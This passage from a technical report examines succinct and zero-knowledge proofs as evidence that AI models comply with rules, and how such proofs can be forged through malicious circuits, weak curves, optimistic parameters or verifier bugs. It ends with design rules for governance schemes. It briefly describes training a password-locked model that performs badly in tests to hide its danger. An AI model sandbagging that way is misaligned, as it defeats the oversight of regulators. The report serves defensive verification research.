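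If the regulator can see the model's answers, it doesn't need a scoring circuit. The developer can prove each answer separately, and the regulator can score them itself. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. But the proofs would occupy nearly 19 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours. The developer could combine them into a much smaller recursive proof, but that would require putting a hash function inside the circuit.

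### Fairness and training data

A fairness proof follows the same pattern with a different final calculation. Suppose a model approves 620 of 1,000 loan applicants from one group and 290 of 500 from another, and the rule allows a gap of five percentage points. The rates are 62% and 58%. The circuit can avoid division by multiplying both sides by the sizes of the groups and checking that

|620 × 500 − 290 × 1,000| ≤ 0.05 × 1,000 × 500.

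The left side is 20,000 and the right side is 25,000, so the model passes. The result holds only for the applicants in the dataset. A developer that chose the dataset could pick applicants for whom its model looks fair, so the auditor should supply the dataset or at least approve it.

To prove that a document is absent from the training data, the developer can hash every training document, sort the hashes and commit to the sorted list. If the forbidden document's hash is 50, the developer opens two neighbouring entries on either side of it, say 41 and 58. In a sorted list, 50 would have to appear between them, so it is absent. The developer also has to prove that the whole list is sorted, since 50 could otherwise be elsewhere in the list.

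This test finds only exact copies, because adding one comma completely changes a document's hash. The commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on this list and nothing else. To show that, the developer needs a proof of training that uses the same dataset commitment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such proofs, which tie fine-tuning to the origin of the data and to a declared policy. The final proof is about 4.1 megabytes.

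### How far the published attacks apply

The circuit for a known transformer is determined by a short description of its dimensions, rounding rules and tables. Sable includes a digest of this description in its Fiat-Shamir hash. Solberg insists that the server must never supply the digest, because the server could then choose the tables. For an open model, anyone can compute the digest from the published weights and conversion program. Not letting the server supply the digest also stops a prover from substituting a circuit like C\*.

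Like the systems Fenzi attacked, Sable hashes a description of the equations rather than the full list. But Sable's description is a list of dimensions and constants, which can't compute a hash the way an attacker's program can. Sable also commits to the intermediate values early, which hinders the basic GKR attack because those values would include the predicted challenge.

The developer of a closed model still chooses the weights, which act somewhat like the program in a universal circuit. But the attacks on universal GKR circuits target systems that commit only to the witness, and a similar attack on a model would require a network that can compute both the commitment and the hash. Nobody has demonstrated this for a production transformer.

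These features protect Sable better against diagonalization than its formal error bound does. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 in the random oracle model, but the broken GKR-based argument was also secure in that model. Song gives computer-checked proofs of round-by-round soundness for FlashProve-Next, but they also leave open whether the system is secure outside the random oracle model.

JSTprove is the inference tool that most closely resembles the broken system. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes it as a GKR-based toolkit that runs on Polyhedra's Expander. If a developer uses it to turn its own model into a circuit, the verifier should rebuild the circuit from an agreed architecture and require a patched version of Expander. DeepProve, from Lagrange Labs, combines sumcheck with GKR for lookups and supports GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. Its exposure depends on what it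 commits to before the first challenge and on who prepares the circuit. *DiFR* describes zkLLM, another sumcheck system, as interactive. Diagonalization doesn't work against a live verifier, but a provider that wanted to publish zkLLM proofs would need the Fiat-Shamir transform.

ZKML, a similar tool called ezkl, and *NanoZK* (2026) all translate models into circuits for Halo2, and *NanoZK* makes a separate proof for each layer. Halo2 doesn't use GKR, and its prover commits to a table that includes the intermediate values, so the 2025 attacks don't apply directly. Fenzi's work is more relevant, because a compiler generates the circuit. Fenzi's examples are Spartan and Aurora rather than Halo2, but it makes sense to take the same precaution and include the compiled circuit in the first hash. ZKTorch also uses a compiler and doesn't use GKR as its main protocol. It accepts a model file from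 the developer, but only with supported layers, which is much more restrictive than accepting any program.

FlashProve is also outside the GKR family, and its circuit is for a particular model. Its team includes Chiesa and Fenzi, who have worked on the security of the Fiat-Shamir transform. The team proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

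Recursive systems need more caution. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion and the Fiat-Shamir transform to produce constant-size proofs for a version of DeepSeek. Banning hash functions in circuits would be impractical for such a system, so the verifier must control the circuit another way. Outsiders can't begin this analysis for some commercial products. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the proof system behind Attestable, a service launched in 2026, is undisclosed.

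Proofs of model properties are open to the same attacks as the inference system they build on, and they add a custom calculation. For a test score, that calculation is a few comparisons and a sum, so a regulator can easily write the code for it or score the answers outside the proof. Claims about training data are harder to protect because they may need document hashing inside the circuit, a recursive proof of training, and company-specific filtering rules. If the company writes that code, testing can't rule out an attack like the one in Theorem 2.

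## Other ways the same proofs can fail

A developer needs some control over the circuit or the program to carry out a diagonalization attack. Other failures would let it forge a proof even about a circuit that the regulator wrote. For example, the elliptic curve that the proof system relies on may turn out to be weak, or the verifier's code may contain a mistake.

### A weak elliptic curve

On 6 December 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many succinct proofs use, "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026).

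An elliptic curve is a set of points that we can add together. Multiplying a point G by a secret number τ is easy, but finding τ from G and τG, known as the discrete logarithm problem, should be infeasible. Many proof systems publish such multiples during a one-time setup, and the participants then delete τ. Anyone who recovered τ could forge proofs.

KZG, a common polynomial commitment, shows how. The commitment to a polynomial f is the point f(τ)G. To prove that f has the value v at z, the prover supplies another point, qG. The verifier then uses a pairing, an operation that can multiply two numbers hidden in points, to check that

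q × (τ − z) = f(τ) − v.

Let f be 3 + 2X and let τ be 10, so that f(τ) is 23. At z = 4 the true value is 11, and q = 2 passes the check because 2 × (10 − 4) = 23 − 11. An honest prover finds q by dividing polynomials, which works only for the true value. A cheating prover who wants to claim the value 5 needs q = 3, because 3 × (10 − 4) = 23 − 5. A prover who knows τ can find this q with one division, but a prover who doesn't has no feasible way to compute the right point.

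The pairing also lets an attacker move the problem of finding τ from the curve into a finite field. For BN254, the elements of that field are about 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits long. *Pairing-Friendly Elliptic Curves* (2022) explains that researchers once estimated the security of 256-bit curves in this family at 128 bits, meaning that an attack would take about 2^128 steps. They lowered the estimate to around 100 bits after improvements to the number field sieve, a method for solving the problem in the finite field. *Security Analysis of Pairing-based Cryptography* (2023) also gives 100 bits for the similar curve BN256. In *BN254 security level*, the auditing firm Zellic estimates about 102 bits for BN254 and notes that the cryptocurrency Zcash moved to another curve, BLS12-381, for this reason.

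Thaler's figure for 2^64 evaluations of SHA-1 is about $45,000. At roughly that price per step, 2^100 steps would cost about $3 quadrillion. But according to CoinLab, Drake thinks that well-resourced adversaries could already attack the curve. If they can, there must be a method far faster than the ones behind the published estimates.

CoinLab found no report of an actual attack. The privacy service Tornado Cash held about $444 million when the warning came out, and Drake said that a single forged proof could drain it. The money was still there, which is some evidence that no thief could forge a proof yet, though a government that could forge one might have preferred to keep that ability secret.

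One day before the warning, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't name an algorithm or mention BN254. CoinLab doesn't connect the two announcements either. They may concern the same discovery, but their timing isn't enough to establish that.

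The AI proof tool ezkl normally uses Halo2 with BN254, partly because Ethereum can check such proofs cheaply. ZKTorch and zkLLM also rely on elliptic-curve commitments, so a verifier should ask which curve a given version uses. Sable and FlashProve use hash-based commitments, which don't depend on discrete logarithms. However, some hash-based zkVMs wrap their final proof in a small BN254 proof that is cheaper to check on Ethereum. A regulator who receives only the wrapped proof still depends on the security of BN254, and should ask for the original hash-based proof.

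A forger who can break the curve needs no influence over the circuit, and recovering τ once lets them forge any number of proofs under the same setup. The repair is to replace the curve, which requires a new setup, new commitments to every model and an update to every verifier. Tornado Cash can't do this because nobody can change its contracts. Moving to BLS12-381 may not be enough. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has extended the Foundation's alert to that curve.

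Old proofs keep some value if a trustworthy record shows that they existed before anyone could break the curve, but an auditor may be unable to tell when that became possible. Old KZG commitments are a bigger problem because someone who knows τ can open them to any value. Even a commitment made honestly years earlier then no longer ties the developer to one set of weights.

### Parameters that rest on a conjecture

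Hash-based proofs don't depend on elliptic curves, but many are short only because their designers relied on an unproven assumption.

In a hash-based system the verifier opens random entries of the prover's table to test whether they come from a polynomial of low degree. If a false table differs from every valid one in at least a fraction δ of its entries, t random openings all miss the differences with probability at most

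(1 − δ)^t.

Suppose the table holds twice as many values as are needed to determine the polynomial. The standard security proofs let the designer take δ up to about 0.29, and reducing the probability to 2^−100 then takes 200 openings. An optimistic conjecture allows δ close to 0.5, which reduces the number of openings to about 100 and makes this part of the proof about half as long.

A table with nearly half its entries wrong may be close to many valid tables. If it is, the commitment doesn't tie the prover to a single polynomial, and each nearby polynomial gives the prover another chance to match a false claim at the random challenge. With 2^40 such polynomials and a field of 2^128 elements, a cheating prover's chance of success could rise from about 2^−128 to about 2^−88.

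*Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) describes a general attack that becomes more likely to succeed as the number of nearby polynomials grows. It then covers a common design that starts from a small field, where arithmetic is fast, and draws its challenges from a larger field built on top of it. Older results in coding theory imply that some tables in this design have a great many nearby polynomials. The resulting attacks affect parameter ranges that deployed systems use.

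Sable also works in a small field. Whether the result weakens it depends on the δ that its parameters assume.

This attack also works without a malicious circuit. The designer can repair the system by opening more entries or enlarging the challenge field, without changing the protocol. Old proofs lose only some of their strength, and a verifier can recalculate their security level from the parameters. A proof designed for 100 bits of security that turns out to offer 80 is still hard to forge. If 80 isn't enough, the developer has to make a new proof, which it can do only if it kept the witness.

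In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) called provable security the only reasonable way forward for the proof systems it wants to use, and set a target of 128 bits. It built a tool, soundcalc, to compare zkVMs on the same basis. The Foundation acknowledges that more security usually means larger proofs, which explains why designers were tempted to rely on the conjecture.

### Coding errors

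OtterSec found essentially the same mistake in Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the Fiat-Shamir hash left out some value that the verifier later used in its checks. In Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64, the missing values included the public claim itself. Suppose that, once the challenges are fixed, the verifier's check is 7V + 4 = 60, where V is a missing value. The prover can pass the check by setting V to 8. If the hash had included V, changing V would also have changed the 7 and the 4. This kind of error lets a prover "prove" that it has a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. OtterSec blames pressure to save hashing time, tests that run only an honest prover, and papers that describe only the interactive protocol.

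The flaw in OpenVM, another zkVM, was in a library rather than in the proof system. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe how their AI auditor, zkao, found it. The library lets programs check pairing equations inside the zkVM. To save work, it accepts a helper value from the prover, but it didn't fully check that the value was of the permitted kind. A dishonest prover could therefore make any false pairing equation pass. Many signature schemes and succinct proofs depend on such equations, so a compliance program that used the library to check an auditor's signature could have accepted a forged one. Programs that didn't use the library were unaffected, and OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed the flaw.

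In all these cases, the attacker only has to write its own proof, and a patch is enough to fix the flaw. The six bugs OtterSec found each took one or two lines of code to fix, although the teams took anywhere from under a week to about four months to respond. Distributing a fix can take more work than writing it. *Incident Report* describes a different error in a pairing circuit, after which the operators of a blockchain network had to issue a new verification key and upgrade the whole protocol, though they lost no funds.

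Patching a faulty verifier doesn't validate the proofs it has already accepted. It could have accepted forged proofs as well as honest ones, so a record of acceptance is weak evidence that a claim is true. Rechecking old proofs with the corrected verifier often can't show which are honest. If the fix adds a value to the hash, all the later challenges change, and the new verifier will reject honest old proofs along with forged ones. The developer then has to prove the claim again from the original weights and data.

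### What AI auditors find and miss

Chaliasos and Pham first gave OpenVM's code to general-purpose models, some with expert-written instructions. The models labelled several findings as critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that agents that each read one folder are poorly suited to a zkVM, because its parts depend closely on one another and two secure modules can be insecure together. zkao, which follows methods their own experts use, then scanned the code for more than nine and a half hours and returned many findings. People skimmed the list, picked out the pairing bug and confirmed that it was real.

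The Ethereum Foundation's security team had a similar experience. Its agents found real bugs in the software Ethereum depends on, including one that let a remote attacker crash a networking component (Baxevanis, 2026, *The triage is the product*). As the title suggests, much of the value came from sorting the real bugs from the rest.

A November 2026 experiment measured how much an AI reviewer depends on being told where to look. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hardware design for post-quantum cryptography whose verifier lacked two necessary checks. Of six review sessions given a plain request, three found one missing check and one found the other. When the prompt described the design in a way that pointed to the faulty parts, all six sessions found both. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single AI review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a verifier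 is sound.

Other systems audit the mathematics instead of the code. *Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* presents agents that map how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another, then look for gaps, hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Hidden assumptions matter most for Fiat-Shamir, because an auditor that checked only whether each line followed from the last would approve the security proof in the random oracle model.

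AI systems are better at developing attacks when they can test them by running them. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes agents that turn an idea on paper into a working attack on a weakened cipher within hours. On stronger versions, where nobody can run the attack, models sometimes miscount the free variables or leave out a necessary component. Human referees can't keep up with the resulting papers. A forged succinct proof is easy to test, because the verifier either accepts or rejects it. AI should therefore be good at finding flaws like the ones OtterSec reported, whether attackers or defenders are using it.

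The same paper criticizes commercial models for often refusing to help with legitimate cryptographic research. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding more safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Their statement also cites Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of GKR, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

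### Repairing a flaw and escaping a theorem

Adding the missing value to Jolt's hash fixes the error, and the protocol's original security argument then applies again. A designer can also replace BN254 without changing the rest of the design. But the theorem of Khovratovich and colleagues still applies if a designer replaces the hash function with another of similar depth, so the designer has to change the design itself or control who writes the circuit.

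But a theorem that applies to many systems can do less damage to any one of them than a coding error does. If someone breaks BN254, every later proof that relies on the curve is suspect, no matter who wrote the circuit. With the 2025 attack, by contrast, a regulator who wrote a fixed circuit independently of the developer and kept a copy can still rule out a substituted circuit like C\* years later, by checking that the digest in the old proof matches that of the copy. If the circuit runs the developer's own program, the regulator would also need to have kept and understood that program.

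## What the attacks mean for AI governance schemes

No AI rule in force appears to accept a succinct proof as evidence of compliance, and the main proposals for verifying international agreements don't depend on such proofs. The attacks therefore don't undermine any existing scheme. They matter for schemes that governments might build as proofs come to require less computation, and the danger in those schemes depends mostly on who writes the circuit.

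### Succinct proofs in current proposals

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about advanced AI could reduce the risk of an arms race. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call zero-knowledge proofs potentially ideal for such verification but "more speculative" than the alternative they prefer. They doubt that most governance questions can be put in the form of such a proof, and they think the proofs take too much computation to be practical at scale.

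Harack and colleagues prefer confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets two parties compute on each other's secret data and see only the result. A state's data centre would produce commitments to everything it computes. The state would later reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, where the verifier's tests would run on the data itself. The researchers add that dramatic progress on zero-knowledge proofs could overturn many of their conclusions. They wrote this in July 2025, before Sable and FlashProve greatly reduced the computation needed to prove inference.

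*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, none of which is a succinct proof. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

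The term "zero-knowledge" can mislead here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses it for repeating parts of a training run inside a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think this could be feasible in one to five years. The method uses no succinct proof, so the 2025 attack doesn't affect it. A later MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, centres on limits to the scale of training, and claims about scale take the most computation to prove.

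Proposals for domestic audits give succinct proofs a larger role. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full zero-knowledge auditing suits audits on demand, where the extra overhead is justified by confidentiality that lighter methods can't match. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the idea to American bank supervision, where every examiner who reads a model's weights might leak them. It notes that general proof systems establish one property, such as accuracy or fairness, while a bank's supervisor also expects sensitivity tests and monitoring for drift. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints, but treats verifying claims about how larger models were produced as a longer-term goal.

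The checks that AI companies have accepted so far depend on people. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published commitments don't include cryptographic proofs.

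### Four ways to produce the circuit

The published attacks work only if the prover can shape the circuit, a program the circuit runs, or a program that generates the equations. Institutions can grant or deny the prover that freedom.

| Arrangement | Does the prover have the freedom the attacks need? | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regulator writes the circuit | No, unless the circuit runs the developer's program | The regulator may be on the prover's side |
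| A standards body publishes one circuit | No, with the same exception | Developers may contribute code |
| The developer writes the circuit and the regulator inspects it | Yes, unless the inspector finds the malicious part | Disguised hash computations |
| A compiler converts the developer's code and the verifier sees only a digest | Yes | The verifier depends entirely on the proof system's own defences |

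A national regulator is usually independent of the companies it supervises, so a circuit it writes is good protection at home. Under a treaty, however, the regulator's own government may be the prover. Harack and colleagues note that some agreements make every state both prover and verifier. If a state wrote the circuit for proofs about its own laboratories, its treaty partners would be in the same position as a regulator that accepted a developer's circuit. Each partner could instead write its own circuit for the others to use, but a state with five partners would then have to prove every claim five times.

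The prover also has reason to distrust a circuit written by the other side. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Zero knowledge wouldn't help, because the proof reveals the circuit's output, which here is the secret. The prover must therefore be able to read the circuit and refuse it.

If a standards body publishes the circuit, both sides can read it. As with Sable, a few dimensions and rounding rules determine the circuit for a known type of transformer. The body could therefore publish a program that generates the circuit, and every verifier could run it and compute the digest. The weak point is the committee, since developers' engineers often help write technical standards. Under Theorem 2, a contributed component could pass every test and still allow forgeries.

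The body could make this harder by finishing the circuit before it chooses the hash function. A malicious contributor might then build every likely hash function into the circuit and let the witness select the right one, so the precaution works only if the choice is hard to guess. A public record of who wrote the circuit, and when, would at least give verifiers some evidence that it was chosen independently of the hash function, as Gjøsteen suggested it should be.

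If the developer writes the circuit, an inspector looking for unexplained hash computations may miss a disguised one. It would be safer to use the inspection only to learn what the circuit should compute, and then have the regulator's engineers write a replacement from a plain description. A function that hashes its own digest would stand out in such a description, and the developer would not control how the new circuit was written.

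When the verifier sees only a digest of the circuit, the prover is free to choose a circuit that makes the attack work. The verifier can use the digest to check that two proofs are about the same circuit, but not to learn what the circuit contains. Fenzi's remedy of hashing the generated equations can't be used here, because the verifier's side would need the program to generate them. Even with that remedy, the developer of a circuit for a vulnerable GKR system could write C\* directly into the source code. A zkVM can have the same problem if its circuit is public but the developer's program is secret.

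### Inspecting a circuit without exposing the model

All the safer arrangements require someone other than the developer to know what the circuit computes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a proof of training as showing that the developer followed some public algorithm, but leading developers keep their algorithms secret. Harack and colleagues think that algorithm code may be the most sensitive item a state would have to declare. The code could also hide a violation. For example, it could train a model to perform badly unless the user supplies a password, so that a dangerous model looks harmless in tests. Verifiers would therefore want to read the code even if nobody had discovered the diagonalization attack.

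A scheme could move the architecture into the witness, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do with their private training specification, so that the public program reveals nothing about the model. But the specification is also a kind of program that the developer chose, and the more architectures it can express, the closer the system comes to the universal circuits that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. A standards body could limit the developer's options by publishing a list of layer types and sizes from which the developer chooses privately. A cap on the number of layers would also make it harder to fit a hash computation into the model.

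Another option is closed inspection. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues propose that human assessors work in a neutral facility and send out a single bit for each judgement, such as compliant or not. The facility could compile the developer's code into a circuit, compute the circuit's digest and publish it only if the assessors approved. Verifiers would then reject proofs with any other digest.

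No one can wipe an assessor's memory, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. They add that in extreme cases assessors might have to live in isolated facilities, but they consider this unworkable in most situations.

A state that has built such a facility could run its tests there without using succinct proofs. The proofs would still save work, because assessors would inspect each architecture once and verifiers could then check any number of proofs anywhere. Harack and colleagues observe that with some cryptographic proofs, a verifier has to trust only its own computer. After the 2025 attack, a verifier that uses a vulnerable system must also trust whoever approved the circuit.

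Harack and colleagues also describe a registry that would list each algorithm's hash, its owner, and a public judgement by the owner's national regulator. Other states would see only the hash and would have to trust a foreign government's judgement of the code. To strengthen the scheme, they suggest an escrow that requires the owner to publish the code after a few years. Because the published code would have to match the registered hash, outsiders could eventually search it for a hidden attack. This would deter only a government that expected to still care about exposure by then.

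### The case that the attacks matter little

Anyone who wants to cheat has easier options than forging a proof. A compliance proof covers only the work that a developer declares, so a state could have unauthorised training runs and data centres without making any proofs. Harack and colleagues explain that undeclared work is much harder to rule out because a state that shows inspectors one data centre can't show them that it has no others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ways to detect both unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres.

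A developer could also cheat easily by supplying false inputs. It could give a forbidden dataset an innocent name and then produce a valid proof of training on that dataset. It could also submit a password-locked model to a properly run test. Neither method requires expertise in cryptography or a circuit that has to pass inspection. This fits the view in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the attack it describes won't lead to practical attacks.

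The argument is weaker when verifiers can count the chips. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it verifiers can account for, the less remains for secret work. Suppose a state has 100,000 known chips and gives its partners proofs that account for 95,000 of them. The partners conclude that a secret run could use at most 5,000. If the proofs for 30,000 chips are forged, the state could use up to 35,000 chips for a secret run, including those in its declared data centres, while its partners would still calculate a maximum of 5,000.

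Verifiers can also limit false inputs by having an auditor choose the inputs, as in the scoring proofs that Xia and colleagues describe. But if the developer wrote the circuit for a vulnerable proof system, it could use the attack in Theorem 2 to "prove" any score on the auditor's inputs. Forgery becomes more attractive as verifiers block easier ways to cheat. Harack and colleagues expect cheats in general to switch methods in this way, for instance by turning to cyberattacks if states improved the protection of their hardware.

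### The case that a forged proof is worse

A forged proof would leave fewer traces than a hidden data centre, which needs chips, electricity and staff that could each reveal it. The forgery requires a few cryptographers and one circuit that the verifier has accepted. It succeeds on the first attempt, passes all the verifier's checks, and can be repeated each year. Verifiers who think they have mathematical evidence may also stop looking for other signs of cheating. Governments employ skilled cryptographers who work in secret, and a government that feared falling behind in AI would have a strong motive to use them.

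A forged proof hides a forbidden training run, but the run still needs chips and electricity, so power meters, network taps or whistleblowers could reveal it. A state can avoid the risk of being caught this way only if its partners have given up those checks.

A diagonalization attack also leaves evidence, because the proof is tied to the digest of the malicious circuit. If the circuit's code becomes available, experts can search it for the hidden hash computation. In the attack with a rewritten circuit, the committed witness contains a circuit digest where the model's weights should be, so opening the commitment would expose the forgery. The state could refuse to open it, but Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation. An AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation.

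The claim that a forgery leaves no trace is more accurate for a broken elliptic curve, where there is no malicious circuit to find.

For now, the attacks matter little to AI governance, since no agreement depends on compliance proofs. That would change if a treaty accepted such proofs in place of meters and inspections, because a cheating state would then have to defeat only one check.

### Design rules for compliance proofs

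Circuits should be fixed and public before any developer makes a proof with them. Each verifier should independently generate the circuit from published source code and compute its digest. Even a small later change should trigger a new review, since rewriting a circuit can make an attack possible even if it still computes the same function. Harack and colleagues recommend building verification systems in the open, with rewards for people who find flaws, while keeping the content of tests secret so that developers can't train for them. The test questions can stay secret when the circuit is fixed and public if the circuit takes them as an input.

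The regulator should send live challenges when much depends on the proof, such as when a state claims that its largest training run stayed below a treaty limit. Choosing the test questions is not enough, because the proof's own challenges would still come from the hash function.

For routine claims, a regulator could accept one-message proofs and repeat a random sample live, using the same circuits and commitments. Suppose that a developer forges 20 proofs and each has a one-in-ten chance of selection. All 20 escape with probability

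0.9^20 ≈ 12%,

so the regulator catches at least one forgery 88% of the time. The regulator must make the selection only after the developer has handed over the proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* mentions two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that similarly sample parts of a training run.

The most important claims should also have proofs from two independent systems. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both. The 1% figure holds only if the weaknesses are unrelated, but OtterSec found essentially the same mistake in six proof systems.

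Two GKR-based systems with different hash functions wouldn't be independent either. A prover who writes the circuit could include both functions in it and use the witness to select the one needed for each proof. Combining several hash functions into one challenge has the same flaw, because a circuit can compute the combination too. The two systems should instead use different protocols and separately written code, and at least one should make the prover commit to the intermediate values.

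Automated comparison can help find coding errors. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that runs the same program on many zkVMs and a reference simulator, then reports important disagreements. The tool wouldn't expose a circuit rewritten as in Theorem 2, because that circuit's outputs are all correct.

Developers should keep what they need to prove their claims again, including weights, training data, settings and random seeds. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies saved during training would need about 81 terabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with the training itself, but developers would have to protect the stored weights from theft. Harack and colleagues suggest making commitments with several hash functions in parallel. This precaution helps here because the old commitments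 would still bind the developer if someone broke one of the functions. The rules should also set a deadline for making a new proof after a proof system fails, and a penalty for missing it.

Physical and human checks should continue alongside the proofs. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the layer closest to ready, although these depend on how loyal the people involved are to the violator. Chip- and sensor-based checks still need substantial research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), verifiers need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A succinct proof can help verify how known chips are used and what declared models can do, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre.
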